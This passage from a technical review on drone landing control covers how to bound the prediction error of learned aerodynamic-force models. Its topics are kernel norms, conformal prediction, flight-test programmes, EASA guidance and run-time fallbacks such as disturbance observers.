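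Measurements give only a lower bound on the norm. For example, if two noise-free measurements are several length scales apart, the norm is at least the square root of the sum of their squares. As with the Lipschitz constant, the true value could be much larger. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) states that finite data generally give an underestimate, and that the heuristics people use in practice invalidate the safety guarantees. It proposes estimating the norm from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as samples are added. This is more principled than guessing, but the estimate can still be too low if the function has a bump where there are no samples, because the bump doesn't affect the measured trend.

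Many engineers avoid the question by using a band of three standard deviations. The band would contain the true value at 99.7 per cent of inputs if the true function were a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process. Ataei and colleagues tested such a band on a cosine, using a Gaussian process trained on 1,000 samples, and the true value lay outside it at 36 per cent of the test points. The predictions were good, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.045, but the band averaged only 0.02.

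They explain that the standard deviation collapses as the samples become denser. Once the kernel and noise level are fixed, σ(x) depends on the positions of the samples but not on the measured values, so the band narrows with more data whether or not the predictions are right. K-DAREK's worst-case bound had no violations in the same test but was roughly 100 times as wide.

### Noise with heavier tails

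The formula for β assumes sub-Gaussian noise, meaning that large noise values are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution, or rarer. The noise in forces calculated from flight recordings may not satisfy this assumption. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) derives separate bounds for several kinds of noise. Each bound is the sum of a noise term and an exploration term, which is B times a standard deviation that excludes the noise contribution.

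One way to make the noise term hold at every input is to imagine a fine grid over the region, bound the noise at each grid point and allow for the change between points. This requires no measurements at the grid points, but their number affects the multiplier on the noise. Suppose there are 12 input variables, each running from 0 to 1, and every point in the region lies within 0.01 of a grid point. The formula then allows for about 8 × 10²⁶ grid points. With δ = 0.001 and sub-Gaussian noise, the multiplier is 11.9, compared with 4.9 for a single input variable. If the engineer knows only the variance of the noise, the multiplier is about 320 for one variable and 10¹⁵ for twelve.

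Teutsch and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated system with one state x and an unknown term exp(−x²) sin(10x) in its dynamics. The controller has to keep the next state above a limit, so it subtracts the error bound from its prediction before checking a command. If the bound is too wide, no command passes. The bounds were tested with skewed, sub-exponential noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. The bound designed for such noise left an acceptable command at 71.6 per cent of the test states after 1,000 measurements. The bound that uses only the variance and an earlier one by Chowdhury and Gopalan left no acceptable command at any test state at any stage.

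This comparison measures how useful the bounds are rather than whether they hold, and the controller's norm limit, B = 1, is too small. The unknown term is 0.976 at x = 0.157 and −0.976 at x = −0.157. These inputs are more than four length scales apart, so the term's norm is at least √(0.976² + 0.976²) = 1.38, and a full calculation gives about 2.4. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to the experiment, although the comparison is still informative because it uses the same B throughout. B was too small here even though the true function is known, so choosing it wrongly is a serious risk when the function is unknown, as it is for the airflow under a drone.

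### Calibration with measured errors

Conformal prediction gives an error bound without needing a kernel or a norm. Suppose an engineer trains a network, then measures its error at 99 new inputs and takes the 95th smallest error, say 0.31 newtons, as the bound. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. The chance that it is among the lowest 95, and so no larger than 0.31 newtons, is therefore at least 95 per cent.

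For n calibration errors and a permitted failure probability α, the engineer sets the bound to the error with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. If that rank is greater than n, the method gives no finite bound. A 95 per cent bound therefore needs at least 19 errors and a 99.9 per cent bound at least 999.

The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the old and new errors is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The guarantee holds however steep or inaccurate the network is, because a bad network gets a large bound. Like a count of violations, the method limits how often errors exceed a value, but not how far they exceed it.

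The 95 per cent is also an average over inputs (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*). If 90 per cent of the inputs come from hovering and the rest from fast descents, a bound that always holds in hovering can fail on half of the descent inputs and still hold on 95 per cent overall. The figure is an average over calibration sets too. About one in 20 calibration sets of 99 errors produces a bound that holds on less than roughly 91 per cent of inputs.

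### Scoring whole flights

A stability proof needs the error bound to hold throughout a flight, not just for one prediction. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe how to get such a bound from ordinary conformal prediction by taking only the largest error from each calibration flight. With 99 calibration flights, the 95th smallest of these maxima bounds the error throughout a new flight with probability at least 95 per cent.

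They note that a bound along the flown trajectory is enough for the proof, although researchers usually assume one over the whole region. Bounding the error only along the trajectory is much easier, because the drone never visits most of the 12-dimensional region. But it leaves much less data, because a whole flight like the Neural Lander's training flight would supply only one score. Recordings can also miss a peak in the error between two samples, so the score needs an allowance for how much the error can change in that time.

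### Why feedback breaks the guarantee

If a controller uses the error bound, changing the bound changes how the vehicle flies, so the model's prediction errors are no longer exchangeable with those from the calibration flights.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an extreme example in which a command u changes a position x that must not fall below 0. In the model, x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. With one convenient choice of settings, every calibration run starts with x between 0 and 1 and uses the command −1 for one second. The position rises in every run, so all the runs are safe, and the 95 per cent bound on the largest model error is 6.30.

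The engineer now adds a safety filter that allows for this error. The filter requires a command of at least 6.30 − x to push x upwards, but the command actually pushes x downwards, and x falls below 0 within 0.16 seconds from every starting point. A larger margin doesn't help, because at x = 0 the filter's command is at least as large as the margin, and the model's error is twice the command.

The Neural Lander's control law avoids this loop because the error bound appears only in the proof. An engineer can fix the network and the gains, fly the calibration landings with that controller, and use the result for later landings under the same conditions. The problem returns if the engineer finds the error ball too large, raises the gains and keeps the old calibration.

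For controllers that do use the bound, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update it in rounds. They calibrate on flights with the current controller, calculate how much the error could grow under the next one, and add that amount. They get this amount by analyzing how strongly the trajectories react to the change of controller. If the calibrated bound is 0.31 newtons and the change could add 0.09, the next controller has to tolerate 0.40. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) applies the same idea to planning around other agents, who react to the planner's choices.

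Another approach is to give more weight to old errors at inputs that the new controller is likely to visit. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that such weights are hard to evaluate, especially with many inputs, which has limited the use of these methods in practice.

### Bounds that adapt during flight

Online conformal prediction adjusts the bound while the system runs. After each prediction, the controller raises the bound if the error exceeded it and lowers it slightly otherwise. With a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.1 newtons, a violation raises the bound by 0.09 newtons and a success lowers it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when one error in ten exceeds the bound. In the long run, the violation rate approaches 10 per cent for any sequence of errors of limited size, even if the errors are not exchangeable.

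In *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) developed a version of conformal prediction for drones whose network keeps learning in flight. The drones can't measure their acceleration directly, so the method compares predicted and actual changes of state over the last half second. This gives only the error accumulated over that time. To bound the error at each moment, they assume a known limit on how fast it changes.

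Suppose the acceleration error can change by at most 2 metres per second squared each second. An error that peaks at 0.4 metres per second squared needs at least 0.2 seconds to fall to zero, so it changes the velocity by at least ½ × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 metres per second. If the method limits this accumulated error to 0.04 metres per second, the peak is at most 0.4 metres per second squared. If the error could change faster, the same limit would allow a higher peak.

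They simulated a quadcopter flying between obstacles in changing wind. The bound covered the true disturbance 98.77 per cent of the time, against a target of 90 per cent. Another method, based on a disturbance observer, covered it only 50 per cent of the time, and the quadcopter hit an obstacle. With the network's learning switched off, coverage was 94.0 per cent, but the bound was too wide for the quadcopter to pass between the obstacles.

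The result is encouraging, but the theorem guarantees very little over a five-second flight. The method updates ten thresholds in turn, 20 times a second in total, so each gets about ten updates. If the errors can reach 1 unit and the step size is 0.1, the theorem allows the observed coverage to differ from the target by (1 + 0.1) / (0.1 × 10), or 110 percentage points, which is no restriction. The simulated force also includes Gaussian noise, whose rate of change is unbounded. Even over a long flight, the permitted violations could all occur during one gust.

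*Neural Barriers*, by Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), also retrains a network in flight. It uses weighted conformal prediction, which counts recent errors more than old ones. This reduces the effect of changing conditions but does not make the errors exchangeable. The paper gives two ways to calculate the bound. The first estimates the true disturbance from differences between successive states, so the bound's validity depends on how accurate those estimates are.

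The second starts from a conformal bound q on the error in the predicted state and adds smoothness assumptions. With the stated probability, the disturbance error is at most

½ (L_d v + L_a v̂) + (L_a + 2) q

where L_d and L_a are again the Lipschitz constants of the true disturbance and the network, and v and v̂ limit how fast the actual and predicted states change. Even if the state predictions are perfect and q is zero, the first term remains. So the true disturbance's Lipschitz constant, which data can't confirm, is back in the bound.

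The table gives simulation results for a robot circling near one obstacle, with a coverage target of 60 per cent.

| Disturbance | Coverage, estimated disturbance | Average distance from obstacle | Coverage, smoothness assumptions | Average distance from obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls towards the obstacle | 59.4% | 0.16 m | 79.6% | 1.10 m |
| Pushes away | 67.3% | 0.18 m | 82.6% | 1.45 m |
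| Alternates | 63.9% | 0.36 m | 97.3% | 2.62 m |

With several obstacles, the first method's bound covered the disturbance as little as 56.9 per cent of the time. The robot still never collided under either method, so the control rule must have left a considerable safety margin. The second method's bound covered the disturbance more often but kept the robot roughly seven times as far from the obstacle.

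### Deliberately chosen inputs

Neither of these adaptive methods guarantees the bound at an input found by searching for the worst error. The theory behind weighted conformal prediction covers errors that arise in much the same way as the calibration errors, and errors found by such a search do not. The online method's guarantee holds even for an adversarial sequence of errors, but it limits only how many violations occur in the long run. An attacker, or a planner by chance, could still cause violations during the final metre of a landing. A uniform kernel bound covers chosen inputs within its region if B is large enough.

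Adversarially robust conformal prediction extends the guarantee to inputs that someone has altered by up to a chosen distance. For image classifiers, Massena and colleagues calculate how far such an alteration could move the network's scores, then enlarge the set of possible answers to allow for it. They write that earlier methods often gave sets too large for practical use or took too much computation. Networks with a small, known Lipschitz constant make the calculation fast and the sets smaller.

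They also found a mistake in an earlier guarantee on how far coverage falls under attack. The mistake resembles overfitting, and they avoid it by using a separate evaluation set.

For a disturbance model, the increase in the bound is easy to estimate. If the network's predicted force changes by at most 20 newtons per metre of height, a height reading that is off by up to 1 centimetre raises an ordinary bound from 0.31 newtons to 0.51. If the drone is actually 1 centimetre away from the calibrated input, and the true force is subject to the same limit of 20 newtons per metre, the bound rises to 0.71 newtons.

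### From one time step to a whole mission

The same stability proof works with a probabilistic bound. If the error stays below the bound for the whole flight, every inequality in the proof holds, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the bound. With the invented gains of the landing example, if a bound of 0.31 newtons holds throughout a landing with 95 per cent probability, the drone's settled position error stays within 3.9 centimetres with at least that probability. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove results of this kind for both stability and obstacle avoidance.

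The probability has to refer to the whole flight. A one-minute landing with 100 predictions a second involves 6,000 predictions. If each has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of staying within the bound, the chance that all of them do is 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25 per cent. Violations in real flights tend to cluster, so the true chance is probably higher. Without knowing how they cluster, an engineer can only add up the failure probabilities to get an upper limit on the chance of any violation. Here the sum is 6, which gives no guarantee because a probability can never exceed 1.

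To guarantee 99 per cent per landing in this way, the engineer would need a failure probability of at most 1.7 in a million per prediction, and calibrating for that with conformal prediction would take about 600,000 exchangeable errors. If the engineer instead uses only the largest error from each landing, 99 calibration landings are enough, and the bound is the largest error in any of them. But the risk still adds up over a drone's working life. For a 99 per cent chance that none of 1,000 landings violates the bound, the probability of a violation must be at most 1 in 100,000 per landing, which would take 99,999 calibration landings.

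A uniform kernel bound doesn't accumulate risk in this way. Its probability concerns the noise in the measurements and applies once to all later flights together, rather than to each flight separately. Prajapat and colleagues use this to guarantee safety for as long as their system runs, even while it keeps learning. If the bound is false, however, the prediction error may exceed it on every landing that passes through the same states.

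The stated probability also leaves out the risk that an assumption is wrong. Suppose a kernel bound fails with a probability of at most 0.1 per cent and the wind exceeds its limit on at most one landing in 100. The bound then holds on any one landing with a probability of at least 98.9 per cent. If the engineer is only 90 per cent sure that B is large enough, that minimum falls to 88.9 per cent.

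## A test programme and run-time protection for safety-critical use

Flight tests are the main way to find out whether the assumptions behind an error bound are false. No finite set of tests can prove a uniform error bound unless something else limits how fast the true force changes, but tests in a sensible order can rule out the most likely reasons for the bound to fail. The developer should decide beforehand what each result will mean, because a bad flight is easy to explain away afterwards.

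### The steps and what each one settles

| Step | Doubt it removes | Result that should change the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the region, the bound and the tube around the path | The developer might draw the region around the good results | No tube closes: shrink the region or raise the gains |
| Reserve whole flights, one type of manoeuvre and one drone | The network may have memorised its training flights | Errors above the bound in ordinary flights: raise the bound. Only in the reserved manoeuvre: exclude it |
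| Fly the edges and the joint corners | Conditions may be harmless alone but not together | Error still rising at an edge: move the edge inwards |
| Measure the force at inputs that a search has flagged | Regular tests may miss a narrow error | One confirmed error above the bound: raise the bound or cut out the surrounding inputs |
| Repeat with other drones and in other weather | The results may hold for one airframe on one day | One drone clearly worse than the rest: raise the bound, or test every drone before use |
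| Add a margin | The error may be larger between the tests | Tube wider than the task allows: shrink the region |
| Retest after every retraining | The old results describe a different network | Any test fails: withdraw the old claim |

A joint corner is a combination of extremes, such as the fastest descent in the strongest wind on the weakest battery. Seven conditions that the developer can set high or low have 2⁷ = 128 corners. At five minutes per landing, flying all of them takes about 11 hours, which is practical for one drone. For each further drone, six well-chosen landings can cover all four high-low combinations of every pair of conditions, but they could miss an error that occurs only with a particular combination of three conditions.

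Tests at the corners also give little information about the middle of the region. Each landing passes through every height, so height is well covered, but the error could be larger in a moderate wind than in either calm air or the strongest wind. The developer therefore needs some landings at intermediate settings too.

Some inputs that a search flags will be too dangerous to fly. A force sensor under a tethered drone can measure the force at a fixed height and motor speed, but not in a fast descent. If nobody can measure the force at an input, the region should exclude that input.

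For faults such as worn propellers, the number of drones tested matters more than the number of flights per drone. If a developer tests n drones from the same production line, the chance that the next one is worse than all of them is about 1/(n + 1). With four drones, that chance is one in five, so their largest error is a poor bound for the whole fleet.

Retraining usually lowers the average error, but it can raise the error at inputs where it was low before. The developer should repeat the measurements at the old flagged inputs and run the search again, since the new network's worst inputs may be elsewhere. If the old reserved flights influenced the retraining, or even just the decision to retrain, the final test needs new ones.

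### A worked example for a landing drone

Suppose the developer starts from the earlier template's claim that the error is at most 0.4 newtons on the path, and that this limit rises by 4 newtons per metre away from it. With the gains of the landing example, an on-path bound of b newtons needs a tube of radius 0.25 b metres. The pad allows 12 centimetres, so b can't exceed 0.48 newtons. Each force measurement may be wrong by up to 0.1 newtons, so the developer adds 0.1 newtons to every measured gap. The results in the table are invented.

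| Test | Largest gap between prediction and measurement | Largest possible error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved landings | 0.22 N | 0.32 N | Keep the claim |
| Edges, one at a time | 0.28 N | 0.38 N | Keep the claim |
| Joint corners | 0.47 N, in a fast descent in full wind | 0.57 N | Limit descents to 0.6 m/s |
| Corners of the smaller region | 0.29 N | 0.39 N | Keep the claim |
| Inputs flagged by search | 0.30 N | 0.40 N | Keep the claim |
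| Four more drones | 0.33 N, with worn propellers | 0.43 N | Raise the bound to 0.43 N |
| Margin of 0.04 N | – | 0.47 N | Accept a tube of 11.75 cm |

At the joint corners, a gap of 0.47 newtons means the true error is between 0.37 and 0.57 newtons. The error may therefore exceed 0.4 newtons, although this doesn't strictly refute the claim. Raising the bound to 0.57 newtons would need a tube of 14 centimetres, which is too wide for the pad, so the developer has to shrink the region instead.

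At 0.6 metres per second and 100 samples a second, no height on a test descent is more than 3 millimetres from a measured one. If the true force and the prediction together change by at most 10 newtons per metre of height, the error can change by up to 0.03 newtons over that distance. This leaves only 0.01 newtons of the 0.04-newton margin to cover all the wind speeds, battery charges and drones between the tested ones. Halving the measurement error would free 0.05 newtons and would probably be cheaper than more flights. The developer also has to start some landings 12 centimetres off the path, because the tube relies on the error growing by no more than 4 newtons per metre out to its edge.

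### Reaching the edge of the region safely

Testers have to fly the fast descents before anyone knows whether they are safe. Liu and colleagues propose working up to them gradually. The drone starts with gentle trajectories and flies a more aggressive one only if the worst motion predicted for it is still safe.

Their method, robust regression, trains the predictor against an imaginary opponent. The opponent picks the least convenient force that still roughly matches certain averages in the training data, and the predictor minimises its loss on the trajectory that the drone will fly next. In the solution, the predicted variance of the force at an input is

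σ² = 1 / (2 r θ + 1/σ₀²)

Here r is the input's frequency in the training data divided by its frequency on the planned trajectory, θ is a learned weight, and σ₀ is the standard deviation the developer assumes before seeing any data. The model becomes less certain where training data are scarce. For example, if σ₀ is 1 and θ is 50, the standard deviation is 0.1 at r = 1, 0.7 at r = 0.01, and 1 at an input with no data.

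Liu and colleagues derive two error bounds. One limits the average squared error on the planned trajectory to W times a quantity that depends on the fit to the training data, the flexibility of the network and the number of samples. W is the density ratio, the largest factor by which any input is more common on the planned trajectory than in the training data. Suppose fast descents make up 1 per cent of the training data and half of the planned landing. Then W is 50, and an average squared error of 0.01 could grow to 0.5, or a root-mean-square error of 0.7 newtons. If the planned landing includes states that the training data lack entirely, W is infinite and the bound gives no limit. Even when W is finite, the bound limits only the average error and assumes that the training samples are independent.

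The other bound limits the largest error within a distance e of the training data:

|error| ≤ A + (L_d + L_a) e

This has the same form as the nearest-point bound, with the Lipschitz constants of the true force and the network, but A comes from the predicted variance and a training tolerance instead of the largest measured error. That substitution is doubtful because the training condition behind it matches averages over the data, so one badly predicted recording could have an error larger than A. A developer can avoid this by setting A to the largest measured error plus an allowance for noise.

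Liu and colleagues turn a force error into a motion error by extending the error ball to velocity. Velocity matters for landing because they count a touchdown at more than 1 metre per second as a crash. With the gains of the landing example, each newton of prediction error allows 0.125 metres of position error and 0.5 metres per second of velocity error, so an error of 0.4 newtons could add 0.2 metres per second to a planned touchdown speed.

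The algorithm works through a fixed list of candidate trajectories:

1. Predict the force and its standard deviation along each candidate.
2. Calculate an error bound for the candidate, and from it the tube that contains the worst possible motion.
3. Discard every candidate whose tube includes an unsafe state.
4. Fly the quickest landing that remains, add the recording to the training data, retrain and start again.

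The implemented version replaces both derived bounds, which are hard to evaluate, with a constant β times the largest predicted standard deviation along the trajectory. Liu and colleagues set β to 1 for the drone and 0.5 for a pendulum. These values are too low for the high probability they intend, because a Gaussian error exceeds one standard deviation 32 per cent of the time and half a standard deviation 62 per cent. Using the largest standard deviation makes the bound somewhat more conservative, but a developer who wants 99.9 per cent at a single input needs a β of about 3.3, and a larger one to cover a whole flight.

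In the simulated landing test, the algorithm began with slow descents and moved on to faster ones while the drone stayed safe. It reached shorter landing times than versions that used Gaussian processes. A four-layer network trained on the Neural Lander's flight data supplied the "true" aerodynamic force, so a similar network could learn it easily. The simulation had no gusts and no effects missing from the original recordings. The test is evidence that the procedure works under those conditions.

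After each flight of a real drone, the developer can compare the largest recorded error with the bound the algorithm gave for that trajectory before the flight. If the error exceeded the bound even once, the next flight should not be more aggressive.

### What aviation authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or act under human oversight, so it probably does not cover a drone that lands unsupervised.

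Under the guidance, the developer should define an operational design domain, which is roughly an operating region. The domain has a range for every parameter, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Experts should review the ranges and their dependencies. The test data should share no data points with the training data. This separates the two sets only weakly, because neighbouring rows from a single flight count as different data points and can be split between them. The test data should ideally come from real operation, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example near the limits of flight.

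EASA also requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap between the error in development and the expected error in operation. One formula in the guidance depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With 35,000 independent samples, a VC dimension of 10,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance that the bound fails, the formula gives a bound of about 0.75, which is almost uninformative if the error is a failure rate between 0 and 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion samples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data, and suggests that developers derive bounds from a large test set in the meantime.

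Since these bounds concern the expected error, a developer could meet this objective in full and still have no value for ε_m.

Another objective requires the developer to verify the model's stability over the whole domain, meaning that small disturbances such as sensor noise don't change its output too much. A Lipschitz bound on the network is direct evidence of stability, but not of accuracy. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 similarly defines stability as giving an output that doesn't change when the input changes in specified ways.

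To assess robustness, EASA asks for tests on edge and corner cases, inputs outside the domain, and adversarial inputs. It also suggests adding adversarial inputs to the training data, in which case the developer needs new ones for testing. It considers formal verification promising but so far limited to local evaluations. For now, EASA will not accept applications with networks that keep learning in operation, which rules out a controller that retrains its disturbance model in flight.

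EASA (2026) opened a newer version, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until 12 August 2026. It adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with a person present only remotely or not at all. Binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would incorporate them into the rules for each area of aviation.

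SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are late with their joint industry standard (ARP6983 and ED-324). In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the supporting information is due in June 2027. A developer who needs approval now has to agree the details with the authority case by case.

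There is also no settled way to show that tests cover the whole domain. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds no comprehensive process in the literature that meets EASA's requirements for both completeness and representativeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. For a system that prevents mid-air collisions, they cut the space to be verified by about 60 per cent without losing any safety-relevant combination, and they list the regions that the data don't cover. Such a list would be just as useful for a disturbance model, because the developer could exclude those regions or fly there next. But a region counts as covered if it contains data, and the error between data points can still be large.

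In September, EASA (2026) advised Asia-Pacific aviation authorities to ask applicants where the operational domain ends, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will detect drifting data and unexpected behaviour in service. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) likewise requires environmental conditions to be monitored during operation and checked against the training distribution. Tests before approval are therefore only part of the safety case, and the drone also needs run-time protection in case the prediction error exceeds its assumed bound.

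### Limiting the output and checking the distance from the data

The simplest protection is to clip the network's output at a fixed limit. This acts immediately and keeps extreme predictions from reaching the motors. Bounding the error also requires a physical limit on the true force. If the true force is at most 3 newtons and the output is clipped at 0.5 newtons, the error ball in the landing example has a radius of 44 centimetres. The clip still lets through wrong predictions below 0.5 newtons, and a tight clip also cuts off correct predictions of strong forces.

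A distance check compares the current input with the recordings and reduces the network's contribution when the nearest recording is too far away. With 35,000 recordings and 12 input variables, running the check 100 times a second takes about 42 million small calculations per second, which a flight computer can easily do. The check can act before the controller uses the prediction, so the only significant delay comes from the sensors. However, the developer needs the Lipschitz constant of the true force to choose a threshold that gives any guarantee, and with 12 input variables, a threshold that strict may trigger the check constantly.

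A distance check on the network's inputs also can't detect a change in a condition that the network doesn't receive. Zhang and colleagues used a network with five inputs, evidently height, vertical speed, thrust and two tilt angles. When they put a sloping board beside the landing zone, the force changed, although the five inputs could stay the same. A distance check could therefore have missed the change. Separate sensors or the operator must monitor the wind, the floor and the battery.

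### Comparing predicted with measured acceleration

A drone can also estimate its prediction error directly, by subtracting the modelled and predicted forces from its mass times its measured acceleration. This detects errors whatever their cause, including hidden conditions, but only after they have begun to affect the drone.

The delay comes from noise in the velocity readings. If each reading may be off by up to 1 centimetre per second, the estimated average force over 0.2 seconds may be off by up to 0.15 newtons for a 1.47-kilogram drone. To avoid false alarms while the prediction error is within 0.4 newtons, the alarm threshold must be 0.55 newtons. A sudden error of 2 newtons triggers the alarm within about 0.07 seconds, even with worst-case noise, but a lasting error of just under 0.7 newtons might never trigger it. A shorter averaging window would detect large errors sooner but need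 a higher threshold, so it would miss more moderate errors.

These delays are long compared with the end of a landing. A drone descending at 0.5 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in 0.2 seconds. Cherenson and Panagou compute their run-time bound by comparing predicted and measured motion over half a second, during which the same drone would descend 25 centimetres. For the first half-second, their controller has no measured error and relies on a deliberately large initial margin. Their method also assumes a limit on how fast the error changes, and the simpler alarm works only if errors last long enough to show up in the average.

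### Switching to a baseline controller

When a check fails, the drone can switch to the same control law with the prediction set to zero. The stability theorem also covers this case, where it requires a limit on the true force but no assumption about the network. If that limit is 3 newtons, the error ball has a radius of 37.5 centimetres.

The fallback also needs enough height to work. If the alarm takes 0.2 seconds and the drone descends at 0.5 metres per second, the drone has to be roughly 48 centimetres above the floor when the fault begins, and higher still if the fault adds downward speed before the fallback takes over. Below that height, the switch comes too late to guarantee anything. The developer can make the drone descend more slowly over the last half metre, or build the landing gear to withstand the hardest touchdown that the bound allows.

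The risk may be smaller than calculated here. In the Neural Lander's tests, the drone with the baseline controller stayed up on the air cushion instead of crashing. If a developer can show that the missing force near the floor always pushes upwards, the fallback will err on the safe side by keeping the drone too high. That would be much harder to show over a table edge or in gusty wind.

The fallback should stay on until the drone has landed or climbed away. If the drone returns to the network as soon as the alarm clears, it may switch back and forth several times a second, changing the thrust abruptly each time.

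### Correcting the error with a disturbance observer

An observer leaves the network on, estimates the disturbance it has missed, and cancels that too. Neural-ESO, a controller by Zhang and colleagues, runs a small simulation of the drone during flight. The simulation includes the nominal model, the network's prediction and a correction. If the real drone is higher than the simulated one, the simulation is missing some upward force, so the correction increases until the two agree.

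How quickly this happens depends on a setting called the bandwidth, ω. The correction changes at a rate of ω³ times the gap between the measured and simulated positions. If the network's error is constant, the correction removes it completely after a short time. If the error keeps changing at a rate c, the correction lags behind, and the part that remains is

3c / ω

With ω = 15 per second and an error that changes by 2 newtons each second, 0.4 newtons remains. Doubling the bandwidth would halve this, but it would also make the correction four times as sensitive to noise in the measured position. At ω = 15, a 1-millimetre oscillation of the position reading at the worst frequency adds about 0.13 newtons. At ω = 30 it adds about 0.5 newtons, so the total gets worse. (Zhang and colleagues don't state their bandwidth, so these values are invented.)

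An abrupt change is even harder for the observer to track. The force on a drone crossing a table edge might change by 3 newtons within 0.02 seconds, while an observer with ω = 15 takes a few tenths of a second to catch up. This is why the proof requires limits on how fast the true force and the control input change.

The proof doesn't show that the network helps. The observer has to follow the true force minus the network's prediction, and the proof bounds the rate of change of this difference by L₁, the bound for the true force alone, plus a term proportional to the network's Lipschitz constant. The guarantee is therefore tightest for a network whose output never changes, which is the same as having no network, so the case for including one has to come from experiments.

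The table gives the average height errors in centimetres. For the figures of eight they are root-mean-square errors.

| Flight | Neither | Network only | Observer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary landing | 10.95 | 2.49 | 1.84 | 0.37 |
| Landing beside a slope | – | 3.74 | 0.66 | 1.53 |
| Fast figures of eight near the ground | 4.08 | 5.47 | 1.91 | 4.09 |
| The same, after retraining | – | – | – | 0.89 |

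The network and observer together were the most accurate in familiar conditions, but the size of their advantage is uncertain because there were only five trials and the observer alone had a standard deviation of 1.89 centimetres. In both unfamiliar conditions, the observer did better without the network. When the two were combined, the observer removed only part of the network's error, and in the fast flights the combination was no better than the plain controller. For this drone, the best response to a warning of unfamiliar conditions from the distance check or the acceleration alarm would have been to turn off the network and keep the observer.

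Lowering the network's Lipschitz limit from 1 to 0.5 reduced the combined error beside the slope to 0.63 centimetres, about the same as with the observer alone, but raised the combined error in ordinary landings to 0.71 centimetres.

The observer made it safe to record the 30 seconds of fast figures of eight used to retrain the network. The labels were the total force estimated in flight, so they include the observer's lag as well as sensor noise. Developers who use such labels have to include the lag in the measurement error. The improvement to 0.89 centimetres applies to the manoeuvre that supplied the new data, and the retrained network would need the full test programme again. The observer adjusts a force estimate and doesn't change the network's weights, so EASA's exclusion of learning in operation probably doesn't cover it.

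Zhao and colleagues go further and calculate in advance how wrong such an estimate can be. Their estimator updates every T seconds. Between updates the drone can move only a limited distance, so the force can change by at most its Lipschitz constant times that distance. At 1 metre per second, with a constant of 6 newtons per metre and T = 0.01 seconds, the change is at most 0.06 newtons. The full formula includes several factors that make the bound larger. They suggest tightening it by simulating a few chosen disturbances, but the result would then be an empirical estimate instead of a guarantee. Before the first update, the only available bound is the largest possible force.

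A small enough T would in theory make the estimate as accurate as desired after that first interval, but computing speed and sensor noise limit how small T can be. Rapid corrections can also make the drone less tolerant of delays in the control loop, so Zhao and colleagues smooth the correction with a filter. The filter delays the correction, and the controller depends on the network's own prediction until the filter catches up. Their error bound for the filtered estimate therefore includes an extra term, which is the nearest-point bound on the network's prediction error multiplied by the square root of the number of control inputs.
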